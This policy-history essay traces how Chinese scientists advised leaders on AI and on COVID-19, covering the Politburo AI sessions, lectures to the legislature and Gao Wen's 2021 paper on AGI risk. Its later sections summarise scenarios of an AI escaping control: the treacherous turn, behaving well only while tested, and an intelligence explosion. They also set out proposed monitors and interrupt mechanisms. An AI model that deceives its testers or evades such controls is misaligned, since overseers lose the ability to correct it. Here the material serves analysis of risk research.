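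The plan has much less on danger. It lists effects on jobs, law, privacy and international relations, and calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". By 2025 China was to have its first AI laws and some ability to assess and control the technology's *anquan*. A short section on supervision calls for test methods, an early-warning mechanism and attention to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The closest the plan comes to mentioning loss of control is a proposal that countries jointly study "robot alienation", an obscure phrase it doesn't explain.

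Even so, the plan has more on safety than Pan's article does. He quotes without comment the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race", and later judges that machines are unlikely to surpass general human intelligence within sixty years. Li Meng was less sceptical. He told the briefing that, in the prevailing international view, AI would be close to the human level around 2050, but he still considered its effects controllable on the whole. On the public record, Pan's study doesn't seem to have given the leaders of 2017 any warning about frontier AI to reject.

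### The rival explanation: AlphaGo and Washington

Many American accounts explain the plan without mentioning the academy. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion. CFR's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat* calls the match against Lee a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. In a book excerpt published by the Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee says that moment was Ke's defeat (Lee).

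The Ke match came ten months after the academicians' proposal, too late to have prompted the plan. Most of the drafting must have been finished by then, though the match could still have helped the plan win final approval. The Lee Sedol match is a much more plausible trigger, since it came four months before the proposal.

In an article published by CNAS (2017), an American think tank, two professors who advise the Chinese government credit the AlphaGo matches with spurring the country's politicians to act. The professors had said this to the *New York Times*, which is also the source for the "Sputnik moment" in Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017), so the story has fewer independent sources than its popularity suggests. The two professors had helped to shape the plan, so they are very unlikely to have meant that AlphaGo made advisers unnecessary.

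Scientists themselves used AlphaGo's victory over Lee to argue for investment in AI rather than for caution. *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), a proposal in a Chinese science journal about developing the country's AI industry, opens with the match. It treats talk of human extinction as sensational and then turns to the money that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were putting into the field.

American policy reports are a weaker explanation. The Obama administration published three on AI in late 2016, according to Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). By then the leadership had accepted the academicians' proposal and the academy was at work. Chinese drafters probably read the American reports closely and could have borrowed from them, but the reports can't have prompted the decision.

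Both stories also leave out how far AI policy had come before July 2016. Xi had talked about AI and robots to the academies' assemblies in 2014 and 2016, as the academician Li Deyi recalled in Zhejiang Online's *未来的15年到20年,将是人工智能的时代*. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year AI plan to carry out a 2015 internet policy, available in English as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. China would probably have had some national AI strategy by 2018 without Xu or Pan. The match seems to have made the strategy more urgent. The academy had the experts to write it and gave it its research agenda.

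### A warning of danger, January 2020

Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist in Guangzhou and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, became famous during the SARS epidemic of 2003, when he publicly contradicted official claims that the disease was under control. On 20 January 2020 he told state television that the new coronavirus in Wuhan was spreading from person to person. He said one patient had infected fourteen medical workers.

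By then the authorities had been receiving reports for more than three weeks. On 27 December 2019 a Wuhan hospital told the local disease-control centre about an unusual pneumonia. Three of the patients were from one family, which suggested that the disease might be contagious. On 31 December the city announced 27 cases and said it had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. A few days later police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group.

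In a speech that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in February 2020, Xi said he had given instructions on the COVID-19 outbreak at a Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. Xinhua's report of that meeting at the time didn't mention the disease, and nobody has published the instructions.

On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials. According to internal documents later obtained by the Associated Press, he called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS and said that clusters of cases suggested it could spread between people. Thailand had just confirmed the first case outside China. The national disease-control centre privately moved to its highest emergency level. Officials did not tell the public about the warning or the emergency, and on 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood held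 a banquet for tens of thousands of families.

The commission sent Zhong to Wuhan that same day, leading a team of senior experts. They concluded on 19 January that the virus was spreading between people, and on 20 January they briefed the premier, Li Keqiang, in Beijing. State media published Xi's first public instruction on the outbreak later that day, and Zhong's television interview followed in the evening, so the interview can't have caused the instruction, although the private briefing may have. Zhong was also not defying anyone this time, because the government had chosen him to investigate and let him announce the result on state television.

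Policy changed quickly after that. The government applied its strictest class of infectious-disease controls. On 23 January it closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, and by 25 January the Standing Committee had set up a central group to run the response. Li Lanjuan, another engineering academician on Zhong's team, has said that she urged the leadership to seal the city. Wuhan's mayor said that about five million people had already left, and that a local government could release information about the epidemic only with authorisation from above.

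The leaders took one of the most expensive decisions in recent Chinese history within days of hearing from the experts, which some would call a success for scientific advice. But the record doesn't show how much of this was due to Zhong's influence and how much to the evidence. Other doctors and officials had given much the same warning earlier without producing public action. Zhong had more prestige than they did, but he also had better evidence. Fourteen infected medical workers were hard to explain without person-to-person spread, and cases abroad meant that China could no longer keep the outbreak to itself.

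### What the leaders responded to

The table compares the three cases. The entries on goals and cost are rough judgements.

| | 863 letter | AI 2.0 study | January 2020 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Probably through Deng's family | Through a former head of the academy, then a seat among the drafters | The health ministry picked the experts, who briefed the premier |
| Fit with existing goals | Very close | Very close | Mixed: it served public health but threatened the economy and the appearance of order |
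| Cost of acting | 10 billion yuan over many years | Large, but spread over years and shared with companies | Enormous and immediate |
| Visible proof | Rival programmes abroad | AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol | Infected medical staff and cases abroad |
| Speed | Two days for a reply, eight months for a programme | A year from proposal to plan | Three days from the briefing to the closure of Wuhan, but almost four weeks from the first hospital report |

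Access to leaders seems to have been necessary in all three cases, but it doesn't explain the difference between early and late January 2020. By Xi's own account, information about the outbreak had reached the top leaders by 7 January, but the public response still came later. Whether the advice fit leaders' existing goals explains more. Deng and Xi already wanted a technologically strong China, so foreign competition was enough to get them to act on the scientists' proposals. Acting on the 2020 warning meant shutting down a major city just before the Lunar New Year, and leaders wanted much stronger evidence for that.

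This suggests that China's leaders will listen sooner to advice to build something in frontier AI than to advice to stop something. A scientist who asks for a national centre to test dangerous models is in roughly Wang Daheng's position, since the centre would cost little by AI industry standards and would suit the leadership's existing goals. One who asks the state to halt the training of its most capable models is closer to the position of the doctors in early January 2020. That scientist would be asking leaders to give up growth, and perhaps a lead over the United States, because of a danger that other experts dispute.

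That second request would probably succeed only after an accident. The accident needn't happen in China, since foreign events helped persuade the leadership in all three cases. A serious loss of control at an American company might prompt China's leaders to act on AI safety, as AlphaGo prompted them to invest in AI. But officials could also take it as proof that foreign models are unreliable and that China should hurry to build its own, much as the 2016 journal proposal used AlphaGo to argue for spending.

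For scientists who fear loss of control over AI, the proof that would convince leaders might arrive at the same time as the disaster. The delay in Wuhan did serious harm, but the government could still close the city afterwards and bring the local epidemic under control. The scientists worry that people may not get a second chance to correct a highly capable AI system. China's leaders also remembered SARS in 2020, but they had no comparable experience with AI.

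Between 7 and 20 January 2020, a reader of the official press would have wrongly concluded that Xi had paid no attention to the virus. So someone may have raised loss of control over AI with the leaders even if a Politburo readout doesn't mention it.

None of this shows how often scientists persuade China's leaders. All three cases are famous because the leadership acted, and the letters Deng ignored are not commemorated. The engineering academy's count of leaders' responses to its reports doesn't show this either, because it doesn't separate requests that were hard to grant from those that were easy.

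Huang Wanli, a hydraulic engineer at Tsinghua, is a well-known example of a scientist who failed to persuade the state. In 1957 he warned that silt would fill the reservoir behind the planned Sanmenxia dam on the Yellow River. The state built the dam anyway, and within a few years silt had filled the reservoir as he predicted. In the 1990s he wrote to the leadership opposing the Three Gorges dam, but the state built it even though Sanmenxia had proved him right.

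## What was the Politburo taught about AI in 2018 and 2025?

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI. Gao Wen lectured at the first, on 31 October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, on 25 April 2025. The Party has published neither lecture. In 2018 Xinhua reported only that Gao "explained the issue and discussed his opinions and suggestions", as translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, which gives the 2025 readout in both languages, has a similar sentence about Zheng. Almost everything else in the two readouts comes from Xi, who spoke after each lecture.

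The readouts are therefore good evidence of what Xi wanted officials to do, but not of what the scientists told him. The closest substitutes for the lectures are two long talks on AI that other academicians gave to the national legislature, which published the texts.

### How a session runs

Hu Jintao set up the Politburo's collective study sessions after he became general secretary in 2002, and ChinaTalk says he used them to consolidate his power and promote his priorities. Under Xi they have taken place roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Speakers often prepare for months with Party officials beforehand. After the lecture, the members discuss the subject, and then Xi gives a speech.

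The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes, wrote in 2007 that besides teaching Politburo members, the study sessions send signals to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders and improve their image.

The Politburo sometimes holds study sessions without an outside expert, although CSET's translator says it always invites one. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* lists sixteen sessions between October 2022 and October 2024, and at four of them the leaders spoke themselves. Academicians lectured at three, on basic research, education and new energy. Most of the other speakers came from the Party, the armed forces or state research institutes.

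### Gao's session, October 2018

The 2018 session covered the current state of AI and its trends. Gao, who taught the session, sat on the strategic advisory committee for the 2017 AI plan. ChinaTalk presumes that the session served to clarify how officials should interpret the plan.

Bishop (2018), who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, noted that the Politburo had admitted the same day that the economic situation was getting worse. This helps explain why Xi said China urgently needed AI and other major innovations to "add wealth and enhance strength". He compared AI to the lead goose of a flock because it pulls other industries along. He encouraged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier of research and listed uses for AI from health care and housing to public security.

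Xi turned to risk near the end of his remarks. He asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect national security and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asked for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and for laws to deal with them.

Much of the readout's content had been published before Gao spoke. Xi said the new AI was marked by human-machine cooperation, group intelligence and autonomous operation, which closely match three of the five research directions in Pan Yunhe's 2016 study. The phrase "secure, reliable, and controllable" had already appeared in the 2017 plan. The readout can't show what, if anything, the Politburo learned from Gao.

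### Zheng's session, April 2025

By 2025 the topic had become "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, so it now included regulation. In ChinaTalk's view, the obvious reason for holding the session was DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose models impressed people around the world in December 2024 and January 2025. If officials began planning in January, a few months of preparation would put the session in April. Four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator for companies that build large models, according to *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026).

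Zheng works mainly on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan in the early 1980s. In 1986 he and Xuan Guorong, his master's supervisor, founded an institute for AI and robotics in Xi'an, which Geopolitechs describes as China's first dedicated AI research institution. He later started a national driverless-vehicle contest that people in the industry call the field's "Whampoa Military Academy", after the school that trained many of China's generals in the 1920s.

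He was also an experienced adviser. According to ChinaTalk, he had been chief scientist for information science in the 863 programme and a member of the first expert committee to advise the state on the spread of information technology.

The table compares Xi's remarks at the two sessions, using DigiChina's translation for 2018 and CSIS's for 2025.

| Point | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
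| Purpose of AI | "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition" | "take the lead and gain an advantage" |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | "insist on self-reliance and self-improvement" |
| Chips and software | Not named | "high-end chips and basic software" |
| Applications | "people's daily work, study, and life", as well as industry and government | "highlight application-oriented approaches", mostly in industry and science |
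| Law | "strengthen research on legal, ethical, and social issues", and establish laws | "hasten to formulate and improve relevant laws" |
| Risk | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Early warning and emergency response | None | "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system" |
| International cooperation | None | "international public good that benefits humanity" |

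The clearest change is that Xi mentioned chips by name in 2025, whereas in 2018 he spoke only of "critical and core technologies". By 2025 the United States and its allies had spent more than two years restricting China's access to advanced chips. In 2018 Xi also wanted AI to help with policing, elder care and predicting what the public needed, but none of these social uses is in the 2025 text.

The treatment of risk changed less between 2018 and 2025 than the quotations suggest. In both English versions, the passage on risk and law is two sentences long. In 2018 those sentences end a paragraph on welfare and government, while in 2025 they have their own paragraph. The English has "secure" AI in 2018 and "safe" AI in 2025, but both translate the same Chinese phrase, which begins with *anquan*.

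The call for monitoring, warning and emergency response is an addition, but not a new idea. The 2017 plan already included a call for an early-warning mechanism. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments by specialists on the 2025 readout, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI identified similar mechanisms in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 revision of China's national emergency plan. The emergency plan suggests a mundane explanation for Xi's words. His staff may have applied the government's usual approach to emergencies to AI, without any scientist having persuaded them that AI could escape human control.

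### What specialists made of the 2025 text

Bishop read the 2025 session as mostly about industry. In Sinocism, he called the passage on chips bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. He thought Xi wanted AI to spread through the economy much faster. He even saw the paragraph on international cooperation as a smart response to a draft American rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power.

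Two contributors to the forum also stressed competition but disagreed about what China was competing for. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China thinks it can win by putting AI to use rather than by racing to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and summed up their mood as "game on for AI supremacy". Loke's reading fits the text better, because the headline mentions applications and the text never mentions AGI.

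Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment paid more attention to the paragraph on risk, calling it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He expected regulation to follow soon and thought the session made CnAISDA, the new network of safety institutions, more credible. ChinaTalk's anonymous author went further and concluded that the thinking of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan was "finding resonance at the very top". As evidence, the author cited documents that CnAISDA handed out in Paris that February, which mentioned early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Xi also spoke of early warning, but he didn't mention catastrophe, which is what distinguishes the Paris documents from ordinary emergency planning.

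The phrase "public good" presents a similar problem. Singer traced it to a statement that IDAIS scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk called a connection plausible but noted two differences. Xi said "international" where the scientists had said "global", a change that Xinhua's English report hid. More importantly, the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because every country benefits when one of them reduces a shared danger. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a paragraph on helping poorer countries get it. If he did borrow the phrase from the scientists, he or his staff turned an argument for caution into one for spreading Chinese technology.

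Helen Toner of CSET was struck that Xi didn't mention generative AI, large language models or agents, let alone superintelligence. She also thought the choice of Zheng, an "old-school" researcher in vision and pattern recognition, showed a lack of special interest in these subjects. ChinaTalk drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same choice, arguing that both Gao and Zheng had been vocal about risk, so Xi's chosen experts resembled Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, scientists who warn about advanced AI, more than Yann LeCun, who doesn't share their fears.

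Toner's argument is stronger. Gao published his paper on the dangers of AGI in 2021, so it can't have been a reason to choose him in 2018. That leaves only Zheng, and the warnings ChinaTalk reports from him are general, such as calling AI a double-edged sword.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute suggested that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is useful and has basic safeguards. She based this partly on Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift", a phrase also popular with AI researchers abroad. But in the readout, the phrase refers to how scientists do research, so it is weak evidence of policymakers' views on AGI.

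As far as Wagner and Zhou knew, no Chinese leader had called AI risks "unprecedented" before this speech, and high-level documents rarely give safety a whole paragraph. But they thought Xi was amplifying existing policy rather than changing it, and doubted the speech would bring new standards much sooner. They considered it plausible but unconfirmed that frontier risks were on the agenda.

Most of the text is industrial policy, and the risk paragraph is probably only a modest sign of greater concern. That concern is compatible with the industrial policy, because a government that wants AI in every factory has good reason to worry about accidents there. Nothing in the text suggests that the "unprecedented" risks are loss of control rather than fraud, cyberattacks, unemployment or political content.

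### Later meetings

United Daily News pointed out in July 2026 that AI is the only frontier technology on which the Politburo has held two study sessions. The Politburo doesn't appear to have held a third by early October 2026.

The leaders have kept discussing AI at other meetings, mostly as an economic matter. Xi told ministers at their first formal meeting of 2026 that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. He warned them about reckless spending by provinces, some of which had already built data centres that were partly idle.

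On 28 April 2026, an ordinary Politburo meeting on the economy called for the full rollout of "AI+", the state's programme to put AI into every industry, and for better AI governance. 星島頭條's *中央政治局籲深入整治「內捲式」競爭 全面實施AI+行動* (2026) summarised the official statement, in which AI takes up only a few phrases. The Politburo repeated this wording almost unchanged on 30 July, as Harbin's city broadcaster (2026) reported in *下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？*. Neither statement mentions early warning or emergency response, but both are too short for such detail, so the omission doesn't mean that the leaders had dropped the idea.

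Zhou Zhihua spoke to the CPPCC about AI and training talent in 2025. On 1 June 2026, Wong Kam-fai of the Chinese University of Hong Kong lectured there on the "intelligent economy", according to China Daily's *CPPCC holds popular science lecture on building new paradigm of intelligent economy* (2026).

### What Tan Tieniu told legislators in 2018

On 26 October 2018, five days before Gao's lecture, Tan Tieniu gave a talk on AI to the standing committee of the national legislature. CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL* gives the date. Tan was a computer vision expert, an academician and deputy secretary-general of the Academy of Sciences. The English text of his talk, Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, is long enough to show how much he emphasized each topic.

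Tan spent much of his time on China's position in AI. He praised its many patents and papers, then told the legislators that the gap with the United States was "not small". By his count, American researchers had published 1,325 high-quality papers on frontier topics, compared with 248 by Chinese researchers. The United States had more than 850,000 AI professionals, while China had just over 50,000. No Chinese company was among the world's top ten makers of AI chips.

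His main example of the harm this could do was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that the United States had cut off from American parts earlier that year. He said China had to build its own chips and basic software to avoid "repeating this disaster". He also warned that local governments and investors were rushing into AI and could create a bubble.

Tan told the legislators about a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on the malicious use of AI, and said that Chinese law on AI was lagging behind and needed an open system of supervision. He also listed "loss of control over security" as a possible social problem. But he called the belief that robots would rule the world within thirty years a misconception that could harm the development of AI, and he wanted scientists to calm the public's "panic". He thought general AI was still in its starting phase.

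Many scientists held this view in 2018, and Tan had some grounds for it. The legislators still heard reasons to invest and to write laws, and a senior academician assured them that the most extreme fear was mistaken.

### What Sun Ninghui told them in 2024

Sun Ninghui's lecture to the same committee on 26 April 2024 is a more useful test, because by then ChatGPT had appeared and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had started IDAIS. The legislature posted the text on its website on 30 April, according to Geopolitechs, which translated part of it. *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (Backer, 2024) reprinted the whole Chinese text. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) called it a rare look into Beijing's thinking.

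One of Sun's five sections covered risk. He began with false information and discussed digital doubles of politicians, forged videos of leaders, fake news sites, fraud with cloned voices and indecent images of celebrities. One example was a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering. In another, criminals imitated an executive's voice and cheated a Hong Kong company out of 35 million dollars.

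He then said that the models produce confident-sounding falsehoods and stories told from the standpoint of Western values, that they collect sensitive data, and that users can trick them into producing harmful content. He feared that ChatGPT could give the United States "Chinese knowledge" that China might not have. He proposed better monitoring technology, trustworthy Chinese models and a national AI law with rules on disclosure, audits and accountability.

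Sun gives AGI one paragraph and a footnote that defines it as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. He calls it a very challenging and controversial topic, then describes a bet between a philosopher and a neuroscientist about whether science would explain consciousness by 2023. He doesn't discuss what might go wrong if someone built AGI.

Elsewhere, Sun came close to a warning when he told the legislators that many models improve rapidly once they pass a certain size, and that scientists still didn't fully understand why. Safety researchers often start from this fact, because developers who can't predict when an ability will appear may not be ready for a dangerous one. Sun presented it as a reason the industry needed so much computing power.

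The rest of the lecture is largely about the United States. Sun said that China was following rather than leading, and that its mass-produced chips were two to three generations behind. Nvidia had nearly 20,000 people working on its software platform, twenty times the combined staff of all Chinese AI chip companies. Those companies were also too divided to build a competitive system together.

He saw three options: staying compatible with American technology, building closed Chinese systems for fields such as the military, or joining other countries in an open system based on RISC-V, a chip design standard that anyone can use for free. He preferred the open system. He also recommended that the state treat computing power as public infrastructure, like water and electricity.

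Sun works at the Academy of Sciences' computing institute, and he told the legislators that the institute had proposed the world's first deep-learning processor architecture in 2013. His advice favoured investment in his own field, though it may well have been sound.

The lectures may not reflect what academicians tell the leaders in private, where a smaller audience and no published text might make them franker. Tan and Sun were speaking to a large body, and officials may have edited the texts before publishing them. Still, both academicians wrote thousands of words, with far more detail on competition with the United States than on anything resembling loss of control.

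### What Gao and Zheng probably said

No text supports what follows directly. It is inference from the two men's careers, their assigned topics and the lectures to the legislature.

Gao very probably made much the same points as Tan, since they spoke in the same week on nearly the same subject. He would have described the state of the technology, compared China with the United States and asked for more basic research. He probably also talked about computing infrastructure, because he specialises in video compression, which lets networks and computers handle huge amounts of data, and has worked on large computing systems for AI. Xi called for "intelligent information infrastructure" that day, but officials could have written this without Gao.

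There is little reason to think that Gao warned the Politburo about loss of control. Tan had just dismissed the most dramatic version of the idea in front of senior officials, and Xi did not allude to loss of control in his remarks. Gao might have disagreed with Tan, but his 2021 paper came too late to show whether he did at the time.

The evidence on Zheng is better. Slides survive from his 2023 talk on "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot or a car. According to ChinaTalk, he discussed how machines perceive the world, how well they cope with disturbances, and how people and AI can work together. He also promotes what he calls "intuitive intelligence", which is supposed to help machines deal with an uncertain physical world. When he spoke to the Politburo, he probably spent a good deal of time on robots, vehicles and factories,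 which would have suited Xi's emphasis on applications.

Zheng probably asked for patient funding too. He has said since at least 2016 that China must pursue basic research and practical uses at once, "grabbing with both hands". He has complained that the pressure to publish leaves researchers like "ants on a hot wok" and leads them to choose less ambitious projects. He set up one of China's first undergraduate AI programmes, and Xi's remarks include a call for AI education at every level. Here the lecture and the speech may have overlapped, though the Party could also have chosen Zheng because he already agreed.

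Since the topic included supervision, Zheng must have said something about risk. An engineer who works on driverless cars would naturally think of a machine meeting a situation it can't handle and a person having to take over in time. He could have called for monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures on those grounds alone. He has also said that the humanities, philosophy and law should help deal with AI's risks.

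Yao and Zhang fear an AI system that resists being stopped. Zheng's published views show little sign that he shared this concern. In 2021 he listed three great challenges for the field, one of which was to give machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situations and behaviors". He presented this ability as a goal, but it worries safety researchers, because a system that knows when people are testing it can behave well for the test. He may have changed his mind by 2025, after four years of rapid progress in language models, but ChinaTalk's profile of him contains no evidence that he did.

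## What did Gao Wen write about the dangers of artificial general intelligence?

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), Gao and six colleagues warn of a catastrophic "default result", trace the danger to three sources, and propose safeguards. As director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, Gao also promotes a national computing network that runs partly on Chinese chips.

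### A paper from an academy project

The paper came out on 1 June 2021 in *Strategic Study of CAE*, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's own journal, less than two months after submission. The paper's only listed affiliation is Peking University's computer science department. The academy lists Liu Yuqing as first author, Huang Tiejun as sixth and Gao as last. In computer science the last name often belongs to the senior scientist who oversaw the work, so Gao may have written little of the text himself. Huang's influence is easier to see, because the references include four of his articles, mostly on brain-like machines.

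The academy funded the work through a consulting project whose number is from 2019, the year after Gao's Politburo lecture. The project's title translates roughly as "strategic research on the *anquan* and independent, controllable development of new-generation AI". "Independent, controllable" is a phrase about supply chains that Xi also used in 2025. The academy had therefore combined safety and self-reliance in the assignment before Gao's team wrote the paper.

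Nobody has published an internal report from this project to the leaders. If there was one, it could have covered AGI or only chips.

### What the authors mean by AGI

The Chinese text uses the term *qiang rengong zhineng*, "strong AI", and gives AGI as the English equivalent. It defines AGI as a set of systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each. The paper's concept of AGI also includes consciousness, values and a worldview, which goes well beyond the usual definition. The paper adds that such a machine might have biological instincts or become a "machine with a soul".

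They don't think engineers can build artificial general intelligence just by improving the algorithms of narrow AI. They suggest that within twenty years, more detailed research on human and animal brains might provide the design for a new kind of neural network. It could run on a "neurocomputer", a machine that passes signals in spikes, as nerve cells do. They don't discuss large language models.

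Chinese scientists disagreed about whether anyone should try to build AGI. Zhou Zhihua, who later lectured at the CPPCC, wrote in 2018 that mainstream researchers didn't treat AGI as a goal, and he advised against actively working on it. Huang disagreed in the next issue of the same magazine, arguing that humanity couldn't remain satisfied with weak AI and that the evolution of intelligence was unstoppable. Gao and his co-authors list both views without weighing them. They then say that AGI brings risks and opportunities and move straight to safeguards, which in practice sides with Huang.

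### From self-improvement to catastrophe

Gao and his co-authors expect an AGI system to obey people at first and then increasingly make its own decisions. People design the first version and the rules by which it develops. The system can then design better rules for itself, perhaps much more efficiently than people could, and each round of improvement speeds up the next.

Gao and his coauthors compare human abilities to a landscape with the water rising. The height of the land represents how hard a task is for computers, and the water level represents what computers can already do. In their account, the critical danger comes when the water reaches the task of designing AI. Machines would then replace people in AI research and soon far exceed human understanding, in a runaway process known as the intelligence explosion.

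The authors then argue that people couldn't know whether such a system would still follow orders. They see no need to worry about a weak AI that people can control, but a conscious system that surpassed people in every ability might stop obeying, even if it had behaved well before. They compare this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone hires an agent who may have different interests. An AGI agent could adapt its strategy to what it knew, so tests early in its development couldn't show whether it would be reliable later.

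That is why they call catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, meaning the result if nobody prevents it. In the same paragraph, however, they say that humanity should "design a controlled intelligence explosion" with the right initial foundations, and they don't propose forbidding one.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the "catastrophic" line first among their Chinese examples and credit it to Peking University scientists without naming Gao. They were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search wasn't systematic. Their collection is good evidence that senior Chinese scientists have expressed such fears, but it can't show readers what else those scientists wanted.

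### Three sources of risk and their remedies

Gao and his co-authors name three sources of risk but group their remedies by stage, first research and then application. The table matches the risks to the remedies approximately.

| Source of risk | Example in the paper | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Models that people can't interpret | A medical diagnosis that doctors can judge only by statistics, because they don't know which factors the machine considered | Mathematical theories of deep learning, brain-based designs, and study of what each part of a model does |
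| Unreliable algorithms and hardware | A European rocket that failed because its data had more digits than the hardware could support | Common standards for models, training, data and *anquan*, and attention to safety from the start of design |
| A conscious system that people can't control | A system that writes the rules of its own development | Limits on its actions, outside monitoring, chosen motives and human values |

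To address the last of these risks, the authors would divide the system into a value network, which guides its choices, and an action network, which carries them out. They think the value network would be too complex to restrict directly, so engineers would add explicit rules to the action network to block wrong actions one by one. Monitoring software, which they compare to an immune system, would watch the machine's behaviour, and an outside mechanism would interrupt the machine if it departed from the approved values.

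They accept that this might not hold a superintelligence, so they also want people to choose its motives in advance. They discuss four ways to do that, but say almost nothing about whether the last two would work. Engineers could specify rules or goals directly, but rules would need definitions of "harm" and "human" that worked in every situation, and a machine told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their muscles. Engineers could also start with an agent whose motives were acceptable and make it more intelligent, though its motives might not survive the upgrade. They could give the machine limited ambitions, or they could specify a process by which it works out its own standards.

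Their last and most ambitious idea is to give AGI human values so that it would choose not to threaten people. One method is to generate rules at random and keep those that score best, and another is to reward the system as it learns. But the paper also says that human values come from millions of years of evolution, and that only whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, could reproduce the process. Nobody can make such a copy of a human brain.

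### What they borrowed and where the argument is thin

Much of the argument in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* comes from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gao and his colleagues cite him for the "treacherous turn", the idea that a seemingly obedient system may turn on people once it is strong enough. The four ways of choosing motives are also his. The landscape of abilities comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, by way of a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

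Sheehan also notes that the paper's claims weren't new, and considers the paper important mainly because of Gao's influence among scientists and officials. Its original contribution is mostly in engineering, such as the material on neurocomputers and technical standards.

Gao and his colleagues leave out an important part of Bostrom's case. He argued that a machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, because almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Their argument instead relies on machines becoming conscious, and they never explain why a conscious machine would want to harm anyone. An official who doubts that machines will become conscious could fairly dismiss much of their paper, but Bostrom's argument would still apply.

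Some of the remedies also conflict with the rest of the paper. In the section on interpretability, Gao and his co-authors recommend helping AGI "learn to learn" and develop consciousness similar to a human's, although elsewhere they treat machine consciousness as a source of danger. In the conclusion, they say that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. They also call standardisation a safety measure, but several of the benefits they describe concern faster training and better use of chips. Their example is CUDA, Nvidia's software for its processors.

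Gao and his co-authors give no date for the explosion and no estimate of how likely it is. They don't say what test result should make a developer stop, or who would have the authority to order it. Their policy requests are international cooperation, more specialists (especially Chinese ones) and closer study of AGI policy. Three months later, the governance expert committee published ethical norms in which it called for human control of AI, but no public source links them to this paper.

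Gao Wen and his co-authors write that China lags behind the international frontier in AGI safety research because Chinese academics and companies focus more on developing AI. They argue that China should do more work on safety to catch up.

### Gao's talk in Shanghai

Gao later made many of the same points himself, which matters because a paper with seven authors is weak evidence of what one of them believes. On 5 July 2024 he spoke about AGI at a safety forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum, he divided the risks into technical problems within the systems, dangers from further progress, and ethical problems from both proper use and misuse. He proposed making models easier to interpret, controlling their values, setting technical standards and cooperating internationally. All four remedies were in the 2021 paper, so his proposals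 don't seem to have changed after ChatGPT appeared and altered the public debate.

Sheehan, who sat on a panel at the same forum, writes that Gao described AGI at the conference as a distant possibility. He contrasts this with Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. "Distant" is Sheehan's paraphrase, and Concordia AI's summary of Gao's talk doesn't mention timing, so it is unclear how many years away Gao thought AGI was.

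### Building the computing network

Gao Wen is the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, according to *Wen Gao*, Informa Tech's speaker biography for a June 2026 industry forum. He is also a deputy to the national legislature and served on three successive CPPCC national committees. He can therefore make proposals to the state as a legislator as well as advise it as an academician.

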